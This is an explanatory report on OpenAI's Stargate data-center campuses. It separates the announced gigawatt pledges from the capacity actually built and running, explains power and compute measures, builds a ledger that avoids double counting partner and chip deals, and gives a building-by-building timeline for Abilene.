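# Tracking OpenAI's Stargate: gigawatts pledged and gigawatts delivered

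## What Stargate is, who builds it and what a gigawatt measures

Stargate is OpenAI's name for the data centers that Oracle, SoftBank and other companies are building for it, mostly in the United States. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses them to train its AI models and to run those models for customers. A campus consists of a few very large buildings full of AI chips, plus the cooling equipment, substations and sometimes gas engines that keep the chips running. The industry measures a campus by how much power it can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, estimates that this is enough to serve around a million American homes.

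OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States. In autumn 2026, as far as outside observers could tell, the only large Stargate campus running was the first one, in Abilene, Texas. Both can be true because a company can say it has a gigawatt when it has only signed a contract, and the working chips may come years later. A gigawatt figure can also refer to the chips and their servers, the whole campus, or the power plant next door.

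### The pledge of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced the Stargate Project, which they called a new company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, beginning with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX supplied the first equity. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. The announcement contains no figure in gigawatts.

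That figure came six months later, in OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), which describes the January commitment as $500 billion invested in 10 gigawatts over four years. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described it as a commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029 and declared it surpassed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes plain that OpenAI was counting signed contracts. The wording matters because OpenAI can secure capacity by signing leases, while investing $500 billion takes years of spending.

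The $500 billion is more than 10 gigawatts would cost by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment, or typically $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site. At those rates, 10 gigawatts would cost between $300 billion and $380 billion. Either the $500 billion includes things that Epoch AI's model leaves out, or it would pay for more than 10 gigawatts.

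The "new company" lost prominence sooner than the pledge did. In July 2025 the joint venture had signed no contracts, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Oracle and OpenAI were building Abilene without SoftBank and apparently outside the venture, though OpenAI still called it a Stargate site. That month OpenAI redefined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", covering its dealings with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. By April 2026 Bloomberg Law described Stargate as a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-center plans, and OpenAI wrote that financing and partnership structures "may evolve".

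So how the original venture is doing is poor evidence of how the campuses are doing, and OpenAI decides what counts as Stargate. The sensible working definition of a Stargate site is therefore a campus that OpenAI has named as part of Stargate, whoever owns or finances it.

### Who builds, who rents and who owns the chips

Abilene shows how the contracts fit together. Crusoe is the developer, the company that builds the campus and leases it out. It formed a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). Much of that money is debt. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reports a $2.3 billion loan from JPMorgan for the first two buildings and $7.1 billion from a JPMorgan-led group for the other six.

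Lenders on a project like this depend on the tenant for repayment. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) describes the campus as fully leased, long term, to a single "Fortune 100 hyperscaler" (a company that runs enormous data centers). CommercialSearch names the tenant as Oracle.

Oracle then fills the buildings with chips and sells the computing. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre* that Oracle rents Crusoe's data center and OpenAI buys processing power from Oracle. OpenAI therefore owns neither the buildings nor the hardware at its flagship site. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion per gigawatt, so whoever buys the chips pays about two thirds of the total. Oracle borrows much of the money for its share.

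Oracle disclosed in June 2026 that customers in some of its large AI contracts had prepaid for the chips or had bought them and handed them over, to a total of $75 billion. It is reasonable to assume by default that Oracle buys the chips for its Stargate sites, but each contract needs checking.

Oracle plays the same part at four more sites, with other developers. The arrangement is different at SoftBank's sites. OpenAI (2025) named five new sites in September 2025 and assigned two of them, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, to a partnership with SoftBank. OpenAI is the user at every site. The list below follows Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which describes the situation in April 2026.

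| Stargate site | Developer | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank |

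The two SoftBank entries in the last column are the least certain, because Epoch AI took them from announcements made in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease directly with SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, the same capacity that Epoch AI lists for Milam County. Under that lease SB Energy has the role that Crusoe has at Abilene, and OpenAI is the tenant, without Oracle in between. As the tenant, OpenAI may well buy the chips itself. OpenAI and SoftBank also agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy.

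In August 2026, OpenAI used the same form of contract for a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus under a 20-year lease, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not use the name Stargate, so anyone who includes Pike County in a Stargate total should mention that.

### The stages between an announcement and a working chip

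A gigawatt passes through seven stages, and a different kind of evidence marks each one.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a site or an amount | Press releases |
| Secured | OpenAI has the capacity under contract, built or not | A signed lease or computing contract, usually on the parties' word |
| Permitted | Authorities have approved the buildings or the power plant | Building and air-quality permits in public databases |
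| Under construction | Crews have cleared land and are putting up buildings | Dated satellite images |
| Energized | The building has power and could run, though chips may be missing | A finished substation or power plant; the developer's statement |
| Delivered | OpenAI has received the capacity with chips installed and ready | Oracle's statements to investors |
| In use | OpenAI is training or running models on it | A named model trained at the site |

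Announced capacity is not always built where it was planned. In September 2025 OpenAI counted a "potential" 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene in the total its Oracle sites could supply. By April 2026, Epoch AI reported, OpenAI had decided to put its planned expansion elsewhere, and Microsoft had taken the adjacent site.

Secured capacity is firmer, but it may be entirely unbuilt. OpenAI described its Pike County agreement as securing about 8 gigawatts, but the same announcement made development conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032.

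The middle stages don't always follow the order in the table. At Shackelford County, crews began clearing land in August 2025, but Texas did not permit the 620 gas engines meant to power the campus until November 19, 2026, as Thomas (2026) reports in the newsletter of Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power projects. An earlier permit had covered 210 engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Buildings and their power supply go through separate approvals, so a campus can be under construction while only partly permitted.

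Satellite images show whether a building has a roof, and high-resolution ones show its cooling units and backup generators, but neither shows chips. For the later stages, outsiders depend on company disclosures, which describe progress in inconsistent terms. Crusoe (2025) stated on September 30, 2025 that it had energized the first two Abilene buildings within a year of breaking ground in June 2024. A fact sheet from Oracle (2025), dated one week earlier, lists one building as up and running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates full operation of the second building to late December. All three can be right, because the second building had power by about June and filling it with working chips took roughly another half year.

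"Delivered" is even more ambiguous, because a campus changes hands twice. Vantage promises to deliver the first Shackelford building in late 2026, which Epoch AI notes means handing it over to the tenant. Oracle uses the word for the next handover, to OpenAI. On September 10, 2026, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that six of Abilene's eight buildings "have now been delivered to the customer," according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI assumes this means the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and does not operate the facility. Magouyrk also said how many chips Oracle had delivered at Abilene that quarter, which fits this interpretation but does not prove it. The gap between the two handovers is considerable. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to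 the construction completion date in state filings before it counts a building there as operational.

Abilene is the only site with evidence of use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, and Magouyrk told investors that GPT-6 Astra was trained there too. A finished model proves that a large block of chips worked together for some time, but it doesn't show how much of the campus the training run used.

### IT power and facility power

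Epoch AI divides a data center's electricity into nested layers. The innermost is the AI chips. Around them come the servers that hold the chips, then all computing equipment including network switches, and finally everything else on the site, such as cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone, the third layer. Facility power is the total. The two are related by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

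facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a default ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient sites, and 1.4 for others. Air cooling raises the ratio.

At Abilene, the IT power figure is better documented than the facility power figure. Magouyrk gave 618 megawatts for six buildings, or 103 megawatts each, and Epoch AI notes that Crusoe had earlier reported the same number per building. At that rate, the full campus of eight buildings comes to 824 megawatts. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, but Epoch AI estimates that they were operating by November 1, 2026. For facility power, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. The total for eight buildings is then 1,176 megawatts, which matches the "1.2 gigawatts" in Crusoe's publicity.

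Crusoe's May 2025 press release appears to mix IT power with facility power. Crusoe gave "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 gigawatts for all eight, but eight buildings at just over 100 megawatts each would total only about 0.8 gigawatts. The figures agree if the first is IT power and the second is facility power.

For Shackelford County, the developer, Vantage, advertises IT power rather than facility power. It reports 1.4 gigawatts, which Epoch AI divides among ten buildings of 140 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates facility power at about 2 gigawatts, allowing for hot Texas summers and a closed-loop cooling system, which evaporates no water but uses more electricity.

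| Campus at full size | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.82 GW | about 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County | 1.4 GW | about 2.0 GW |
| Both | 2.2 GW | about 3.2 GW |

Switching from the first column to the second raises the total by over 40%, though nothing more has been built. The more likely mistake is to add the two advertised figures, 1.2 and 1.4 gigawatts. Their sum, 2.6 gigawatts, is neither the IT power nor the facility power of the two sites combined. The advertised figures also make Shackelford look about a sixth larger than Abilene, when its IT power is 70% larger.

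The pledge is ambiguous in the same way, because OpenAI did not specify in its July 2025 or April 2026 posts whether it was counting facility power or IT power. At the ratio of the two Texas campuses, 10 gigawatts of facility power would leave about 7 for computing, while 10 gigawatts of IT power would require about 14 in all. The ratio varies by owner and climate. Across the 96 data centers that Epoch AI covers worldwide, facility power totals 19.6 gigawatts, 30% more than the 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

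A third measure, generating capacity, also appears in headlines. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the Pike County project, for which OpenAI states 8 "gigawatts-IT". The 10 gigawatts in the title refer to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. At Shackelford, the new permit allows 2,582 megawatts of gas engines, well above the campus's estimated peak draw of 2 gigawatts. On-site plants normally need spare engines, so the excess doesn't indicate a bigger data center.

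All of these figures are capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw or generate. Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### The H100-equivalent

Power is a rough guide to computing, since newer chips do more work per watt. To compare sites that hold different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, measured as the most 8-bit operations it can perform per second:

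H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

To Epoch AI's knowledge, most leading training runs use the 8-bit format. Abilene at full size can perform 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. In July 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.6 million H100-equivalents for Shackelford. Shackelford would have about 3.6 times Abilene's computing capacity with 1.7 times the IT power, because Abilene runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Shackelford should get the next generation, Rubin. The projection is uncertain, as Epoch AI had put the same campus at 4.2 million three months earlier.

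Counting chips directly is also difficult, because companies use the word "chip" loosely. Crusoe wrote that each Abilene building would operate up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". A GB200 is a module with two Blackwell chips, and an NVL72 is a server system with 72 Blackwell chips. heise online took the phrase to mean 50,000 modules, or 100,000 chips, per building. Epoch AI reads such phrases as 50,000 chips, and Oracle's deliveries support that reading. Magouyrk reported 131,000 chips delivered at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026, 1.9 times the number in the previous quarter, so about 200,000 over the two. In Epoch AI's timeline, four buildings came into operation over roughly that period, which implies about 50,000 chips each. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each building holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

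## Listing the pledges without counting a gigawatt twice

Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI and its partners announced pledges totaling about 50 gigawatts. Counting each building only once cuts that to about 25 gigawatts of facility power, or 18 to 20 gigawatts of IT power. Most of the difference comes from agreements to supply chips. Chipmakers also measure these deals in gigawatts, meaning the power the equipment will draw, but that equipment will often go into data centers OpenAI has already announced.

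A ledger can avoid counting a gigawatt twice by listing only sites where chips can run and contracts for computing at sites the supplier hasn't named. Chip purchases go in a separate list. When OpenAI announces a new figure for a site already in the ledger, that figure replaces the old one.

### The ledger of sites

The amounts below are those the companies announced. Dates marked "projected" come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, and the other dates come from the companies.

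| Announced | Site | Partner | Gigawatts | Unit | Kind of commitment | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | Abilene, Texas | Oracle, Crusoe | 1.2 | Facility power | Computing contract | Third quarter of 2026 (projected) |
| Sept 23, 2025 | Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, a Midwest site and a possible Abilene expansion | Oracle | Over 5.5 | Not stated | Contract for up to 4.5; the rest potential | Late 2028 (projected) |
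| Sept 23, 2025 | Milam County and Lordstown | SoftBank | 1.5 | Not stated | Partnership to develop the sites | About March 2027 |
| Oct 22, 2025 | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, Vantage | None added | – | Identifies the Midwest site above | Late 2028 (projected) |
| Oct 30, 2025 | Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle, Related Digital | Over 1 | Not stated | Plan to build | Late 2028 (projected) |
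| Jan 9, 2026 | Milam County | SB Energy | 1.2 | Not stated | Lease on a site already listed | Late 2028 (projected) |
| Feb 27, 2026 | No site named | Amazon | About 2 | Not stated | Commitment to buy computing | Over 8 years |
| July 22, 2026 | Effingham County, Georgia | Georgia Power | 3.2 | Power from the utility | Electricity supply agreement | 2028 to 2032 |
| Aug 17, 2026 | Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | About 8 | IT power | 20-year lease | 2028 to 2032 |

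The September entries need the most care. On September 23, OpenAI (2025) announced five new sites and put Stargate at "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity". That total included Abilene and some CoreWeave projects of unstated size. But the Oracle sites could supply over 5.5 gigawatts and the SoftBank sites 1.5, which already exceeds the total even without Abilene and CoreWeave. OpenAI may have counted the 4.5 gigawatts it agreed with Oracle in July instead of the 5.5 the sites could hold. That would leave just under 1 gigawatt for Abilene and CoreWeave, which is tight because Abilene alone has 0.8 gigawatts of IT power.

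OpenAI's 5.5 gigawatts also included 600 megawatts for the Abilene expansion that it later dropped. Epoch AI puts the other three Oracle sites at 5.5 gigawatts of facility power without any expansion, so the September subtotals are only a rough guide. Epoch AI's figures for each site are safer for a running total because they all use the same unit.

The Wisconsin disclosure named a new place and a new developer but added nothing to the total, because the campus was already counted as the unnamed Midwest site in OpenAI's September post. OpenAI identified the site in a note added to that post in October. Michigan did add to the total. Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025) reports a campus of more than 1 gigawatt, and Epoch AI lists it at 1.4 gigawatts of facility power. The July contract with Oracle needs no separate row because the ledger already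 lists the campuses where Oracle is to supply the capacity.

The Milam County lease is the easiest item to count twice. OpenAI (2026) described the 1.2-gigawatt site as "previously-announced" when it signed the lease in January. The lease made an existing pledge firmer, and its 1.2 gigawatts are part of the 1.5 gigawatts that OpenAI had already announced for Milam County and Lordstown together.

### The 10 gigawatts of April 2026

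On April 29, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had passed 10 gigawatts, with more than 3 of them added in the previous 90 days. It didn't publish a list of contracts, but outsiders can at least check which announcements fall within that period, which began on January 29.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, 2 of the 3 added gigawatts came from Amazon. OpenAI's April post doesn't mention Amazon, but the date and size of an earlier deal with the company fit. On February 27, OpenAI (2026) committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, through Amazon's cloud business. The deal added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract. The announcement doesn't name a site or a country, although OpenAI's goal covers only the United States.

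That leaves a little over 1 gigawatt unexplained. The 1.2-gigawatt Milam County lease would fill the gap almost exactly, bringing the total from 2 to 3.2 gigawatts, but OpenAI announced it 110 days before the April post. OpenAI may count contracts from a step after the announcement. Or the remainder may be an undisclosed contract or extra capacity at an existing site. The Michigan campus is too early to explain it, and the Georgia and Ohio campuses are too late.

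Subtracting the 3 gigawatts suggests that OpenAI had secured about 7 by late January. In September 2025 it had expected to secure all 10 by the end of that year, so it was probably a few months late by its own forecast. Its claim to be ahead of schedule relies on the 2029 date it was using by April, which it beat by years.

The figure of 10 gigawatts is believable if OpenAI was counting facility power. Epoch AI's seven Stargate sites come to between 9.3 and 9.6 gigawatts of facility power, depending on how large Lordstown turns out to be, and Amazon's 2 gigawatts bring the total to a little over 11. The same contracts come to roughly 8 to 9.5 gigawatts of IT power, using Epoch AI's usual range of 1.2 to 1.4 for the ratio of facility power to IT power wherever better figures are lacking. If OpenAI was counting IT power, it needed at least another half gigawatt from CoreWeave or from contracts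 that outsiders can't see.

### Georgia and Ohio

The April total does not include the two large pledges of summer 2026, which OpenAI announced without using the name Stargate.

The Georgia pledge is a contract for electricity. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a campus that OpenAI is designing and developing itself, with Georgia Power supplying 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI wrote that the design, financing and operating model still needed significant work. *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that state regulators approved the power agreement in August. Georgia Power will add 3.2 gigawatts of generating capacity, and OpenAI will pay the full infrastructure costs.

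Power supplied by a utility counts as facility power, so the 3.2 gigawatts would leave between 2.3 and 2.7 for computing. That much won't always be available, because OpenAI agreed to provide up to 1 gigawatt of flexible demand, which means cutting the campus's consumption when the grid is under strain.

The local investment figure suggests that plans for the campus are less advanced than plans for its power. Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026) puts the capital investment at $20 billion and gives no figure in gigawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a fully equipped 3.2-gigawatt campus would cost about $96 billion. The $20 billion probably excludes the chips or covers only the first part of the project.

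The Ohio pledge is hard to count because several correct numbers are in circulation. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a "10 GW data center" in which OpenAI will be the customer for 8 gigawatts of IT power. According to NVIDIA (2026), SB Energy and its parent SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW of AI factory capacity".

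The lease should therefore be listed as 8 gigawatts of IT power. About 10 gigawatts is a fair entry for facility power, though generating capacity is only a proxy for what the campus will draw. These figures imply a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.25, which is within Epoch AI's usual range.

The first phase of construction is 800 megawatts, due in 2028. Some reports give it as 4.25 gigawatts, but that is the part of the lease that Nvidia is helping to guarantee, with an option to do the same for the other 3.75. Nvidia expects data centers in that part to enter service between 2028 and 2030. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia backs the first 5 gigawatts of 10. This may be the same guarantee measured in generation, since 4.25 gigawatts of IT power would need about 5.3 gigawatts of generation at the Ohio ratio.

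OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of the campus in Pike County, Ohio, to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) found that plans for the site call for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, but that the developer was so far pursuing a first plant of at most about 2 gigawatts. If Ohio's siting board approves that plant, construction should begin in early 2027 and operation in the third quarter of 2028. Listing the campus in two rows, with 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 and about 7.2 due by 2032, would separate the capacity that relies largely on existing equipment from the capacity that needs new plants and lines.

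### Chips that go into the same buildings

Over three weeks in autumn 2025, OpenAI announced 26 gigawatts of chips from three suppliers. Nvidia makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, and AMD is Nvidia's main rival. Broadcom helps companies turn their own chip designs into products, and it is doing that for OpenAI.

| Announced | Supplier | Gigawatts | Form of agreement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
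| Sept 22, 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 | Letter of intent | First gigawatt in the second half of 2026 |
| Oct 6, 2025 | AMD | 6 | Definitive agreement | First gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026 |
| Oct 13, 2025 | Broadcom | 10 | Term sheet for the racks | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 |

Equipment deals like Broadcom's don't necessarily add new data centers. Engadget's *OpenAI is making its own AI chips with Broadcom's help* introduced the Broadcom deal as "another 10 gigawatts of compute power", following the deals with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. But Oracle had agreed to provide buildings with working chips in them, while Broadcom was providing equipment. OpenAI's law firm on the deal, Morrison Foerster, says the equipment will go into "OpenAI's facilities and partner data centers". Oracle's campuses are partner data centers, so a gigawatt of Broadcom equipment in one of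 them would appear in both announcements.

The Nvidia letter is less clear. OpenAI (2025) described a partnership to build and deploy "at least 10 gigawatts of AI datacenters with NVIDIA systems", and Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion was meant to support data centers and power as well as chips. OpenAI also wrote that the partnership "complements" the work with Oracle, SoftBank and other Stargate partners. A reader could reasonably conclude that the 10 gigawatts would be at additional sites, but the letter named no sites and left the details for later.

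The best evidence of an overlap comes from Nvidia's August 2026 figures. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, or about 16 if Nvidia extends its Ohio arrangement beyond the first 4.25 gigawatts. That increase roughly matches the remaining 3.75 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, so the 12 must already include the first 4.25. Adding Nvidia's 12 to the 8 in the Ohio lease therefore counts at least 4.25 gigawatts twice. The 12 also appears to be an updated total of OpenAI's dealings with Nvidia, so it should replace the 10 in the 2025 letter.

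Replacement chips will later create a second risk of double counting. The Ohio lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia expects to replace the chips there several times. Each generation in the first 4.25 gigawatts could amount to about 1.5 million chips. If Nvidia sells three generations for the same building, it will have supplied three times the building's capacity, but OpenAI will be able to run only one generation's worth at a time.

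However, the chip agreements are too large to overlap entirely with the ledger. Abilene is full of Nvidia chips, OpenAI says the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's, and Amazon's contract is for Trainium. That leaves the six unfinished Stargate sites and the Georgia campus for AMD and Broadcom equipment. Those sites have at most 11.6 gigawatts of facility power, while the AMD and Broadcom agreements total 16 gigawatts. Even if Nvidia got none of that space, more than 4 gigawatts of equipment would have to go somewhere else, and the gap is wider if the suppliers are counting IT power. The equipment might go to other companies' clouds, campuses abroad or sites that OpenAI hasn't announced. Some of it might replace older chips, or OpenAI might never buy the full amount.

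### The headline total beside the ledger

The next table first adds up all the announcements without adjusting for overlap, then counts only capacity not already included. It leaves out OpenAI's April figure, which was a running total. Site figures in the last column are Epoch AI's estimates of facility power where available. Amazon's 2 gigawatts is the announced figure.

| Pledge | Headline gigawatts | Gigawatts in the ledger |
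|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 10 | 0 |
| Abilene, the five September sites and CoreWeave | 7 | 7.9 to 8.2 |
| AMD chips | 6 | 0 |
| Broadcom chips | 10 | 0 |
| Michigan campus | 1 | 1.4 |
| Milam County lease | 1.2 | 0 |
| Amazon computing | 2 | 2 |
| Georgia campus | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Ohio campus | 10 | about 10 |
| Total | 50.4 | about 25 |

Over 40% of the capacity in the ledger is in Ohio, and more than half is at the two campuses announced in summer 2026, neither of which has any capacity due before 2028. A ledger that stopped in April 2026 would total a little over 11 gigawatts.

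The announcements leave some overlaps unresolved. Neither AMD nor Broadcom has tied its gigawatts to particular campuses, and Nvidia's 12 gigawatts can be traced to a site only in Ohio. The table counts CoreWeave's projects as zero because OpenAI gave no size for them, so the ledger is somewhat too low. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI would move the capacity from the dropped Abilene expansion to other, unnamed locations. If it went to a campus already in the ledger, that campus's figure may include it.

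For these reasons, 25 gigawatts is best read as the capacity that has a known location or a known supplier of computing. OpenAI's eventual total could be several gigawatts higher if it carries out every chip agreement. It could also be much lower, because some pledges in the ledger are considerably less binding than others.

### What "secured" commits each side to

A lease puts most of the early burden on the developer. In Ohio, OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity, so it could announce 8 secured gigawatts in August 2026 without owing rent on any of them for at least a year. The developer, SB Energy, still needs permits and financing, so its commitment is conditional too.

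Computing contracts bind OpenAI differently. It committed to consume a stated amount under its Amazon deal, so it must buy capacity as well as having a claim on it. OpenAI valued the Oracle partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, but the deal covers "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, which sets a maximum and no minimum. The Georgia agreement commits a utility to supply power and OpenAI to pay for the infrastructure, but it doesn't require anyone to build a data center, so Georgia shouldn't count as secured computing capacity yet. Leaving it out reduces the total to between 21 and 22 gigawatts.

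The chip agreements range from firm to tentative. OpenAI (2025) described its deal with AMD as definitive, and AMD gave it a strong reason to follow through. OpenAI received a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares on preset terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. The first part becomes available with the first gigawatt and the rest as purchases grow to 6 gigawatts, provided that AMD's share price and OpenAI's progress also reach certain targets. The warrant rewards OpenAI for buying chips but does not require it to buy them.

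The Broadcom deal is harder to classify. OpenAI (2025) called it a collaboration. Verdict reports a term sheet for installing the racks, meaning an outline of a deal that precedes the final contract, while Morrison Foerster refers to agreements on developing and supplying the chips. The companies probably had firm contracts for the chips but only an outline for installing the racks. The Nvidia letter of intent was the most tentative of the three because OpenAI and Nvidia still had to agree on the details.

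OpenAI has a practical argument for defining its goal as securing capacity. Sites, power connections and chips take years to obtain, and OpenAI presents its early commitments as a way to get ahead of shortages. A signed tenant also helps a developer borrow the money to build. On this view, signing the contract is the step OpenAI controls, and only construction remains after that.

The argument is reasonable, but it makes the total a poor measure of progress, because secured capacity can grow by several gigawatts in a day without anything being built. Plans can also shrink. The Decoder noted that by the time OpenAI passed 10 gigawatts, it had rejected the Abilene expansion, paused a project in the United Kingdom over energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. The two foreign projects were never part of the American total, but the Abilene expansion was in the subtotal that OpenAI published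 in September 2025. Without an itemized list, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI ever counted the expansion as secured or, if so, when it stopped.

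## Establishing what is running

In early December 2026, Stargate had between 618 and 824 megawatts of IT power running, all of it at Abilene as far as outside observers could tell. Oracle gave investors the lower figure on September 10. Epoch AI estimated the higher one for November 1, based on how long an earlier building took to finish. Outsiders can't count the chips themselves, so any figure for running capacity combines several kinds of evidence, some much more reliable than others.

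### What each kind of evidence can show

A company statement that gives both an amount and a date is the best evidence available. Oracle installs the chips at Abilene and hands them to OpenAI, so it knows exactly how many are there. Its September statement is also easy to check, because Oracle gave the same quantity in three ways: six of eight buildings, 618 megawatts and 75% of the campus.

A delivery figure is much less useful without a date. Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, a web page about its campuses, puts Abilene at 75% delivered but doesn't date the figure. The small print says the information was current in January 2026, yet the page lists announcements up to October 23. The 75% matches the September statement, so it probably dates from September or later, but readers can't tell from it whether Oracle has delivered more since.

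Builders in Texas register projects with the state's Department of Licensing and Regulation and give an expected completion date for each building. These dates are plans and can turn out too early or too late. One filing gave December 24, 2025 as the completion date for fitting out four data halls in Abilene's second building, which agrees with satellite images from around that time. Another gave a completion date of late March 2026 for the fourth building, but it was not yet running by then.

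Satellite images show what crews have built, but only from the outside. Epoch AI looks for chillers, the machines that carry heat out of a building. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building can't run more chips than its chillers can cool. Substations set a similar limit. Epoch AI noted that in September 2025, Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation that could power two buildings, while a 1-gigawatt substation for the rest of the campus was unfinished.

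Images are therefore better for ruling out that a building is running than for confirming it. A building missing its roof or chillers is certainly not running, but one that has both may still be empty. Epoch AI also checks vehicles, since trucks and construction equipment suggest unfinished work, while neat rows of parked cars suggest that staff have moved in.

The weakest method is to assume that a building will take as long as an earlier one did. This works fairly well at Abilene, where the same developer is putting up eight similar buildings, and sometimes it is the only method available. But any mistake about the earlier building carries over to the later one.

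### Abilene, building by building

Epoch AI's timeline for Abilene uses all four kinds of evidence. The facility power figures below apply its estimate of 147 megawatts per building.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 147 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| Dec 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW | State filing, consistent with images |
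| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 588 MW | Satellite image, plus time to install chips |
| Sept 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 882 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| Nov 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | Pace of an earlier building |

Epoch AI counted only one building as live in September 2025, although Crusoe had announced that two were. Trucks and construction equipment still stood around the other building, and Crusoe hadn't explicitly said that both were fully operational. OpenAI had reported that Oracle began delivering racks in June, and Epoch AI judged that three months was enough time to fill one building with 50,000 chips.

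Oracle later backed up the December step, posting on X on March 9, 2026 that two buildings were fully operational, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. Oracle was rebutting reports that the campus was in trouble, so it had a strong reason to give the highest number it could defend. Capacity's *Oracle and OpenAI abandon Texas AI data centre expansion* quotes Oracle as adding that "the rest of the campus is on track".

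Epoch AI's date of May 23 for the third and fourth buildings is probably a few weeks early. Epoch had no direct evidence for it. It started from a date in April, when Oracle had confirmed only two buildings, and added a month for the next two, which already looked complete from outside. That gave them about the same 16 months from land clearing to operation as the first building. But Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*, a blog post that followed its June 10 results, put deliveries at 42% of the campus, which is about 346 megawatts, or three full buildings and a third of another.

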